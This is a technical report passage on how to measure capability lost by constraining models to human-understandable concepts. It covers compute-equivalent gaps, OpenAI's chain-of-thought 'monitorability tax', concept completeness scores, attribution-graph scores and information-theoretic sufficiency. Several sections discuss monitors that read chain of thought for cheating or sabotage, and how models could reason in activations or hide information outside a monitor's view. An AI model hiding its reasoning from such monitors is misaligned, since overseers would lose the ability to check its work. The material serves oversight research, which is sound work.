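A unit of training compute is only meaningful for a particular recipe, which includes the architecture, the data and the training method. As recipes improve, developers need less compute to reach the same performance.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better training recipes reduce the compute needed for a given capability. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each *e*-fold increase in compute. Among leading models, better recipes added about 0.297 points a year at fixed compute. Dividing the second figure by the first and exponentiating gives a sixfold yearly reduction in the compute needed. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging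 from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mostly because the effect of compute varies among the three families. It is also based on benchmark performance, so it applies only loosely to a loss curve.

If training recipes become six times as efficient each year, a matched-compute fraction of 10% measured against the old recipe becomes 1.7% against the next year's, although neither the model nor the constraint has changed. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a constraint has a matched-compute fraction of 1/10 one year and 1/15 the next, so the capability loss has grown. If the experimenter trains the second constrained model with the new recipe but still uses the old unconstrained curve, the sixfold efficiency gain raises the measured fraction to 6/15, or 0.4, and the loss appears to have shrunk sharply. To avoid this, experimenters have to train a new unconstrained family with each new recipe,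 which is expensive.

The drift can be used to express a loss of compute as a delay. At sixfold a year, a tenfold loss corresponds to about 15 months of progress in recipes. At the top of Ho and colleagues' range, the delay would be seven months, and at the bottom, no amount of waiting would make up for the loss. A delay may be easier to understand than a fraction, but it doesn't mean that the gap closes after 15 months, since unconstrained models also benefit from the new recipes.

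Recipes can also help more at one scale than another. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which the gains differ. A company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, a gain of about 3. The company then uses the 2026 recipe to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ operations, the budget of its 2025 model. The 2025 recipe would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the smaller model, a gain of only 2.5.

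A matched-compute fraction measured for a constraint in a small experiment at 10²¹ operations may not hold at 10²⁵. The two training recipes may respond differently to scale even if the human concepts themselves require no extra compute. The comparison should therefore use a compute budget as close as possible to that of the models developers intend to deploy.

People outside the leading companies often don't know how much compute went into a model. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. An outsider who wants to convert a gap in such a model into compute would therefore lack both a reliable scaling curve and a reliable estimate of where the model falls on it. Open model families like Pythia avoid this problem, but they are far weaker than current models.

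### Inference compute and the monitorability tax

Besides increasing training compute, developers can make up for a constraint by letting a model use more compute on each question. Davidson and colleagues estimated that prompting a model to think step by step improved its results on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would, but used about ten times as much inference compute. The extra inference compute is easier to justify for a model that answers a few difficult questions than for one that answers billions.

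OpenAI has applied this idea to the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that current models produce before they answer. A second model, called a monitor, can read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour. The score is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of sabotage attempts and 5% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

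OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines how monitorability changes with model size. The researchers trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability, measured by the average pass rate on three benchmarks. They found that a smaller model reasoning at length could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more inference compute overall, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

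Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens, and a model with 20 billion parameters needs 15,000 tokens for the same result. The first uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the second uses 6 × 10¹⁴, so the tax is a factor of 3.

But OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability, as Guan and colleagues do. In the example, an operator using 6 × 10¹⁴ operations could instead let the larger model write 3,000 tokens. If that raised its pass rate from 70% to 72%, choosing the smaller model would lower the pass rate by 2 percentage points. A figure for the tax therefore needs to specify whether capability or inference compute was held fixed.

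The evidence is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the exchange rate could differ on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter a great deal to a user whose model writes 15 times as many tokens.

The monitorability tax compares a large model with a small one, neither of which is restricted to human concepts, so it differs from the capability lost by imposing that restriction. Both models pass information through unrestricted activations as well as through the text, and Guan and colleagues explicitly do not require the text to reflect a model's internal reasoning. The score also depends on the monitor. As they point out, a faithful chain of thought in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French, although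 French is as human a vocabulary as English. A better monitor could lower the tax without any change to the models.

The tax could grow even if people had a word for every concept in the largest model. OpenAI notes that larger models also do more computation per token, which gives them more opportunity to reason within their activations instead of in the text. Developers would then have to use much smaller models, with much longer reasoning, to keep the same monitorability.

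## Concept completeness scores

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a score that measures how much of a classifier's above-chance accuracy an experimenter can recover from the concept values alone. The score is meant to show whether a system does badly because its concept vocabulary leaves something out, which a gap in loss or compute does not show.

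The experimenter cuts a trained classifier at one layer. The part before the cut turns an input into an activation, and the part after it, $h$, turns the activation into a prediction. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and its value measures how closely an activation points in that direction (values below a threshold count as zero). The experimenter then trains a map $g$ that turns the concept values back into an activation, passes the result to $h$, and counts the correct predictions:

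$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the accuracy with the best possible $g$, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the original classifier, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden units for $g$ and left $h$ unchanged. Keeping $h$ fixed makes the score specific to the model under study, and training $g$ alone takes much less compute than training a new network.

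One test of the completeness score used a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four automatically discovered concepts had a score of 0.97. With chance at 50%, that corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 88.8%, so relying on only those concepts raised the error rate from 10% to 11.2%.

The score is based on the idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some quantity. If the concept values are a sufficient statistic for the model's output, some $g$ can recover that output and the score is 1. But a score of 1 doesn't show that the concept values are a sufficient statistic, because accuracy depends only on the top-ranked class. Concept values that preserved every predicted class but lost the difference between 51% and 99% confidence would also score 1. Measures based on mutual information can detect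 that loss.

### The XOR case

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that computes an exclusive or (XOR). Suppose three switches are each independently on or off with equal probability, and the model answers "odd" when an odd number of them are on. Someone who knows the state of only one or two switches still has a 50% chance of guessing the answer correctly, so the completeness score is 0. The score is 1 when the states of all three are known.

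A vocabulary that lacks only one concept can therefore score 0. A researcher who labelled the switches one at a time would see the score stay at 0 until the last one, and a method that rates concepts individually could discard all three. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, which average what each concept adds to the score over every order in which the concepts could be added, so each switch gets a third of the credit.

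### A formula for one yes-or-no concept

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, proved that no $g$ needs training when there is one binary concept and a binary prediction. Let the concept $c$ and the model's prediction $f(x)$ each be +1 or −1. Then

$$A_{\text{concepts}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \Pr(c = \ell)\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c = \ell]\,\bigr|$$

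Suppose 20% of images show stripes, and a model answers "zebra" for 90% of the striped images and 5% of the others. If "zebra" counts as 1 and any other answer as −1, the model's average prediction is 0.8 with stripes and −0.9 without. The formula then gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.94, which is also how often guessing "zebra" only for striped images would match the model's answer. Because the target is the model's own prediction, the model's accuracy is 1, and the completeness score is (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.88.

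That figure is inflated because the model answers "zebra" for only 22% of images. Always guessing "not zebra" would match the model 78% of the time and score 0.56 without using any concepts. With 78% as the chance level, the stripes score 0.73. On unbalanced data, the accuracy of the best constant guess is a safer baseline.

### What moves the score

The score depends on $g$ as well as on the concepts. Suppose there are two switches instead of three, and $h$ reads a single number and answers "odd" if it exceeds a threshold. A linear $g$ can get at most three of the four combinations right, for a score of 0.5, while a small multilayer perceptron can get all four right and score 1. The score is defined using the best possible $g$, but researchers can only report the result for the best one they trained. A powerful $g$ can also perform computations that the original model never did, so a high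 score doesn't show that the model uses the concepts.

An easier task raises the score too. Suppose a perfect model identifies ten equally common breeds, five of cat and five of dog, and the only concept is whether the animal is a cat. The concept allows 20% accuracy on breeds, which gives a score of 0.11. If the task is only to tell cats from dogs, the same concept scores 1.

In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) studied networks that classify either whole graphs, such as molecules or discussion threads, or individual nodes in a graph. They grouped the networks' activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a classifier to predict the output from the cluster. On BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph with small house-shaped structures attached, the classifier's accuracy was 0.810 with 5 concepts, 0.964 with 10 and 0.956 with 15.

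| Dataset | Accuracy from the concepts | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.967 | 0.899 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 |

Magister and colleagues call the middle column the completeness score, but it is accuracy with no chance level subtracted. On Mutagenicity, where the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations in a bacterium, they conclude that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, so the score as Yeh and colleagues define it would be (0.713 − 0.5)/(0.869 − 0.5), or 0.58.

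Even that assumes the classifier was predicting the true labels. If its target was the network's own output, the denominator is 1 − 0.5 and the score falls to 0.43. The choice also affects the last three rows, where the concepts score above 1 because they beat the network at predicting the true labels. A score above 1 is impossible if the target is the network's output.

Feng and colleagues argue for using the model's own predictions. They point out that whether an applicant repaid a loan doesn't matter if the question is how the applicant's profession influenced the model's decision. That is right for explaining a model, but true labels are better for measuring lost capability, because reproducing the model's mistakes has no value. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, also describe a version that leaves out the model and measures how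 well the concepts predict a dataset's labels.

### Complete sets that mean nothing to people

A high completeness score doesn't require concepts that people understand. If an activation has 1,000 numbers, 1,000 random directions will generally determine it, so $g$ can reconstruct it from them, except for what the threshold discards. The directions would score close to 1 without meaning anything. Yeh and colleagues show that under strict assumptions, principal components, which capture as much of the activations' variation as possible, maximise a closely related score, though they add that these components are not trained to mean anything to people.

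The number of concepts can also understate the width of the bottleneck. In the film-review experiment, $g$ received four values for each ten-word stretch of the review, so its input contained far more than four numbers. Not all four concepts were easy to name, either. One clearly responded to harsh criticism, and its most common words included "worst" and "awful". The most common words for another were "movies", "like" and "see", and Yeh and colleagues suggest only that it seems to concern plot.

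They therefore tested intelligibility separately, with 20 graduate students. The test used artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the correct label. The students named the shape shared by the image patches that matched each discovered concept. They identified all five shapes when the concepts came from the method of Yeh and colleagues, which rewards both completeness and coherent examples, and 3.9 on average when they came from principal components. Real tasks rarely come with a known list of correct concepts, so this check is harder to do on them.

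### The accuracy gap of concept bottleneck models

The completeness score differs from the accuracy gap, which is the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier minus that of a concept bottleneck model. The completeness score uses concept values taken directly from a trained model's activations, whereas the accuracy gap also includes the bottleneck model's errors in detecting the concepts.

An accuracy gap and a completeness score can also look very different because of their scales. On the bird task of Koh and colleagues, where chance accuracy is about 0.5%, the joint bottleneck was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, which would give it a completeness score of 0.97. The sequential bottleneck was 6.8 points less accurate, which would give it a score of 0.92, even though it made 39% more errors than the standard network.

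Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built artificial tasks whose true concepts they knew. In one, a model sorts pictures of robots into two types according to their body parts. An unconstrained network reached 88% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model before and after the experimenters replaced the uncertain concept values it detected with the correct ones.

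| Concept vocabulary | Detected values | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts that people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The accuracy gap ranges from 3.5 to 16 points on the same task. With the true concepts, the gap comes entirely from errors in detecting them, since the model beats the unconstrained network once those errors are corrected. Correction doesn't fully fix the list that people would make from a sample, because the sample included only six of the ten kinds of foot. None of the list's foot concepts applies to 40% of the test robots, and the corrected model was right on 77% of those, compared with 92% of the rest. In the last three rows, correcting the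 concepts lowers accuracy because the models relied on leakage.

If chance accuracy is 50%, the second row would score 0.94 on the completeness scale with corrected values and 0.73 with detected values. Deciding whether to improve the vocabulary or the detectors requires both scores.

The gap can also narrow without the vocabulary improving. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a design that replaces each yes-or-no concept with a learned vector. With the list of concepts that people would make from a sample, it reached 85.8%, which cut the gap from 10.4 points to 2.2. The vectors carried information that the listed concepts lacked, and a simple classifier could use them to recover the shape of the unfamiliar feet with 99% accuracy.

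Another of their tasks, checking Sudoku boards, has a vocabulary that is complete by construction. A board is valid if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit once, so 27 yes-or-no concepts determine the answer. But detection errors still add up, so a model that independently misjudged each concept 1% of the time would get at least one wrong on 24% of valid boards.

Even so, the constrained models did far better than the unconstrained network. Skirzyński and colleagues let each model pass difficult boards to a person and required 99% accuracy on the rest. Under that requirement, the standard concept bottleneck model could handle about 80% of the boards, and the unconstrained network 2.6%. They think the bottleneck helped by splitting the problem into 27 simple checks. The bottleneck model also learned from labels for every row, column and block, which the unconstrained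 network did not have, and there were only 1,000 boards. Restricting a model to human concepts can therefore help when people already know the exact rule, but they rarely do for the tasks where they most want a powerful model.

Skirzyński and colleagues note that some software now uses language models in the same way. The model answers a fixed list of questions about an input, and a simple rule turns the answers into a decision. For next-token prediction, the closest published equivalent of an accuracy gap comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often an 18-layer model running on a cross-layer transcoder's reconstructions picked the original model's top token. It did so about half the time. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the original's accuracy was 100% by selection and chance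 accuracy was close to zero. This gives a completeness score of about 0.5. The score would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

### Completeness of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also use the word "completeness" for a different quantity. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one prediction. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the features did not reconstruct. Each edge shows how strongly one node drives another. To compare the edges, Ameisen and colleagues take their absolute values and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1.

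*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores based on these graphs. Graph completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features.

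Suppose an output depends on a chain of three steps, and at each step 80% of the input comes from the previous node in the chain and 20% from an error node. Graph completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. With six steps, graph completeness would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would fall to 0.26.

This probably explains most of the difference in replacement scores between the two types of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues compared. In a representative pair of graphs, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer, but graph completeness was similar, at 0.80 and 0.78. Paths are shorter with the cross-layer transcoder. On another prompt, they averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power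 of 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the reported replacement scores. If stronger models reason in longer chains, their replacement scores could fall even if the features capture each step equally well.

Neither score measures lost capability directly. The graph describes the error-corrected model, which matches the original, so a replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that accuracy falls by 39%. The scores also do not track reconstruction closely. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports graph completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although the features explained only 70% to 80% of the variance. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, let features in different layers of Qwen3-8B compete for a shared budget, which improved both reconstruction and the graph scores. But in *Turn-Averaged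 SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the autoencoder with the best graph scores had slightly worse reconstruction than one of the alternatives. Both scores also rose with conversation length, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work.

A complete graph can also be unreadable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph built from all of a model's original neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves no error. People can't follow such a graph, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors, which makes it possible to measure how much completeness is lost to pruning. For one prompt, graph completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

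High scores can also hide an important omission. The graphs take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine which tokens it draws information from. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Unexplained attention patterns do not create error nodes, so neither score falls.

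### Coverage of a written chain of thought

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a model's chain of thought. Its coverage score measures how fully the text contains the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades each text from 0 to 4, and the researchers convert the average to a percentage.

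The grader's instructions include the problem of finding the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A text that states Pythagoras' theorem and works through the arithmetic gets 4. A text that starts its arithmetic from the square root of 3² + 4² without mentioning the theorem gets 3, and one that only mentions the need to compute the square root of 25 gets 2. Complete reasoning in German gets 4 even when the question was in English, because a separate legibility grade covers whether the user can read it.

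Emmons and colleagues graded five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle problems. Coverage ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Emmons and colleagues removed steps from the texts, the scores fell as expected, so the grader can detect gaps. But every model scored so close to the maximum that the scores are of little use for ranking them, and Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences negligible. They intend the scores as a baseline for detecting later declines.

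Coverage would not reveal a loss of problem-solving ability, because Emmons and colleagues grade only correct answers. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems with 95% coverage. After training that forces it to write out every step, it solves 30 with 99% coverage. Its score has improved even though it solves half as many problems, so developers would need to report the number solved alongside coverage. The filter makes sense for Emmons and colleagues' purpose, since confused reasoning on failed problems would otherwise lower the score for reasons unrelated to openness.

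As with a completeness score, sufficient reasoning in the text doesn't prove that the model used it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar coverage scores as graders, but Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's abilities implicitly determine which steps a text may skip. A stronger grader might fill in a missing step without noticing that a person couldn't. If developers upgraded the grader along with the model, coverage could stay near 100% while the reasoning became harder for people to follow.

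## Information-theoretic sufficiency

Information theory measures what the concepts leave out in the same units as a language model's loss, so it captures drops in confidence that a completeness score can miss. It compares ideal predictors, so the definition is exact, but the result can differ greatly from what any real model can achieve.

### The shortfall as extra loss

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

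$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ is how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average.

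Let $X$ be a model's input, $Y$ the target it has to predict, and $C$ the concept values that a network computes from $X$. The conditional mutual information

$$I(Y;X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

is how much the input would add for someone who already knows the concept values. The concepts are sufficient for the target when this is zero. Otherwise it is the sufficiency shortfall. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that most concept models implicitly assume a shortfall close to zero, and argues that real datasets rarely satisfy this.

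Because $C$ is a function of $X$, someone who knows $X$ learns nothing from $C$, so $H(Y \mid X, C) = H(Y \mid X)$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y;X \mid C)$$

Both entropies on the left are also losses. If the true probabilities are $p(y \mid c)$ and a predictor outputs $q(y \mid c)$, its average log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid C)] = H(Y \mid C) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\bigr]$$

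KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $q = p$. The lowest possible loss is therefore $H(Y \mid C)$ for a predictor given the concepts and $H(Y \mid X)$ for one given the input. The shortfall equals the extra log loss of an ideal predictor given only the concepts.

If constrained and unconstrained models each approach their best possible predictions as compute grows, a fixed vocabulary raises the loss floor in a scaling law by the information shortfall, measured in nats.

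Real models are some distance from ideal, so the measured gap has another component:

$$L_{\text{constrained}} - L_{\text{unconstrained}} = I(Y;X \mid C) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{constrained}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{unconstrained}}$$

Suppose the shortfall is 0.10 nats, the constrained model is 0.15 nats above its ideal loss, and the unconstrained model is 0.22 nats above its own. The measured gap is then 0.03 nats. If better training later brings each model to 0.05 nats above its ideal loss, the gap grows to 0.10 nats, although the vocabulary is no worse. The gap can also be negative, as in the Sudoku experiment of Skirzyński and colleagues, where the vocabulary was complete and the shortfall was therefore zero.

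### Four classes and one named feature

Suppose colour (red or blue) and shape (round or square) together determine which of four equally likely classes an object belongs to. The input shows both features, but the vocabulary includes only colour. The entropy of the class is 2 bits. Seeing the input reduces it to 0, and knowing only the colour reduces it to 1 bit. The shortfall is therefore 1 bit, and the vocabulary keeps half of the input's information about the class.

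The best guess from colour alone is right 50% of the time, against 25% by chance. The completeness score is (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 1/3.

The two fractions differ because information measures how many times the concepts halve the possibilities, while accuracy is the chance of picking the right one. Colour cuts four classes to two, which raises accuracy from 25% to 50%. Adding shape would leave one class and raise accuracy to 100%. Each feature supplies one bit, but colour alone provides only a third of the possible gain in accuracy. With ten binary features and 1,024 classes, a vocabulary naming five features would keep half the information, but accuracy would be about 3% and the completeness score about 0.03.

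The completeness score can also be too high. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On half of its inputs, its preferred answer is 99% likely to be correct given the evidence, and on the other half it is 51% likely. A vocabulary that records only the preferred answer leaves accuracy at 75%, for a completeness score of 1. But the remaining uncertainty about the correct answer rises from 0.54 to 0.81 bits, a shortfall of 0.27 bits. The lost information would matter to a doctor deciding which cases need a further test.

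A shortfall in bits is usually more informative than the fraction of information preserved. If the four-class task gained 8 bits of detail that the vocabulary fully covered, the fraction preserved would rise from 50% to 90%, but the shortfall would still be 1 bit.

### Information that a predictor can use

Suppose a bottleneck encrypts its input and passes on the result. The encryption is reversible, so an ideal predictor could recover the whole input and the shortfall is zero. But no person could read the encrypted result, and no practical model could predict much from it. A single concept score can have a similar problem, because a real number with enough digits can encode a whole photograph.

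Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to motivate a different definition. They replace the ideal predictor with the best one in a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$, the predictive family, which could be all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[X](Y)\bigr]$$

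$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer, and $\varnothing$ stands for no input. The family $\mathcal{V}$ must allow predictors to ignore their input, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, V-information is the variance of $Y$ explained by linear regression.

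In the XOR task with two switches, the switches' states hold 1 bit of information about whether the answer is "odd". Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, can do no better than predicting 50% every time, so the states hold 0 usable bits for it. It can use the full bit if a preprocessing step computes whether the switches differ and gives it the result. Features like this create no new information and only make existing information easier to use (*Data Checklist*, 2024).

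Human concepts can therefore help a limited predictor, so two quantities that are equal for an ideal predictor can differ. The loss from *replacing* the input with concepts is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$. For logistic regression in the switch example, with the single concept "the switches differ", this loss is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which means that replacement improves prediction. The benefit of *adding* the input to the concepts is the conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as what one variable offers beyond another. In the example it is 0 bits, because the concept already gives the answer. A developer needs the loss from replacement to decide whether to impose a bottleneck, and the benefit of addition to decide whether to open a residual channel.

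*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise V-information, which applies V-information to individual examples by comparing the probability of the correct answer with and without the input. If a predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.25 with no input and 0.10 after reading the concept values, the concepts contributed log₂(0.10/0.25), or about −1.3 bits. Sorting examples by this number would show where a concept vocabulary misleads the model.

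### Stronger predictors in each generation

As models improve, the predictive family grows. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never raises the conditional entropy, because the larger family includes all the old predictors. If every family can also express how common each class is, usable information never falls as the family grows. It can rise to $I(X;Y)$ for the input, but only to $I(C;Y)$ for the concepts.

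In the four-class example, suppose every generation of models can read the colour label, which gives 1 bit. The first generation extracts only 0.8 bits from the raw images, the next 1.3 and the one after that 1.8. The loss from replacing the images with the colour label is then −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 bits, approaching the full shortfall of 1 bit. The label improves the first generation's performance but limits the later ones, although neither the label nor the task has changed. An experimenter who kept using first-generation predictors would always report a loss of −0.2 bits.

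Updating the family creates the opposite problem if the bottleneck contains hidden information. Suppose the colour score is slightly higher for round red objects than for square red ones. Early predictors treat both as red, but later ones learn to infer shape from the difference. The usable information in the score then rises from 1 bit to 2 and the measured cost disappears, even though a person still can't infer shape from "red".

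The family should be current models when measuring how much capability a constraint removes, and people when checking whether the surviving information is in human concepts. One way to test people is to ask them to predict the target from the labelled values. If models can use much more of what passes through the bottleneck than people can, a small capability loss is weak evidence that human concepts are enough.

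### Estimating information

The probabilities in the four-class example are all known. With real data, researchers have to estimate information from samples, and standard estimators do badly when the variables have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues discuss two such estimators, CPC and NWJ. CPC estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024 examples. If the input held 14 bits about some detailed target and the concepts held 12, both estimates would be near 10 bits, and the 2-bit shortfall would almost disappear. NWJ has no such ceiling, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. If the variance grew by a factor of *e* per nat, 10 more bits of mutual information would require about 1,000 times as many samples for the same precision.

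Training ordinary predictors avoids these estimators but gives only upper bounds on the conditional entropies. On a large enough test set, a predictor's loss is at least $H(Y \mid C)$ if it uses the concepts and at least $H(Y \mid X)$ if it uses the input. The difference between the two losses does not bound the true shortfall in either direction. If the losses are 1.3 and 0.4 bits, the estimated shortfall is 0.9 bits, but the true one could be higher or lower depending on which predictor was further from ideal.

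A more basic problem is that a concept score can have zero sufficiency shortfall regardless of what the concept means. This happens when the score identifies the exact input image, because the image determines everything else. Standard concept encoders are deterministic and add no noise, so two different photographs will usually get slightly different scores. Among a million photographs, a single score for "black wings" could then identify the exact image, which takes about 20 bits, although a yes-or-no concept can convey at most 1 bit. For a continuous input, the mutual information between input and score is typically infinite.

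Researchers can get a finite estimate by rounding the scores or adding noise, but the estimate depends on how much they round or how much noise they add. If a score follows a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 9, adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 leaves 1.7 bits of information about the original score, while noise with a variance of 0.01 leaves 4.9 bits. Two models' estimates can be meaningfully compared only if the noise is part of both models or the experimenter has a good reason for choosing that precision.

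V-information is easier to estimate because it doesn't try to find everything that an unlimited predictor could extract. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, an estimate from $N$ examples is within

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the true value. $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and $B$ limits how large the log probabilities can be. With $B$ = 5 nats and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.27 nats for 10,000 examples and 0.027 for a million. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.05 nats only if the family is simple enough to keep the first term small. For a large neural network the guarantee would probably be too loose to help, and the result also assumes that training finds the best predictor in the family.

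### Sufficient concepts and minimal concepts

Concept scores can keep too little information about the target or too much about the input. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training does nothing to prevent excess information. It requires each score $Z_j$ to predict its concept $C_j$, but a score that encoded the entire input could do that too. They call a score minimal if it holds nothing about the input beyond its concept:

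$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$$

A score can be minimal without being sufficient for the target. In the four-class example, a score that records only red or blue is minimal but has a shortfall of 1 bit. If the score also encodes shape in its decimals, the shortfall is 0, but the score holds 1 bit more than its label conveys.

To encourage minimality, Almudévar and colleagues add noise to the scores and train a small extra network to predict each score from the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the resulting penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, so two x-rays with bone spurs should get the same score apart from the noise. If all the scores together depend on the input only through the true concept values, no predictor that reads them can have a loss below $H(Y \mid C)$. The model's loss then includes the vocabulary's full shortfall, which information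 hidden in the scores could otherwise offset.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information the concept scores hold about the input, while other parts of the training objective preserve the information needed to predict the concepts and the target. They tried two versions, one using a variational bound and the other an estimate of mutual information. The table shows accuracy for a jointly trained bottleneck with continuous scores.

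| Dataset | Unconstrained network | Concept bottleneck | With variational penalty | With estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 89.3% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
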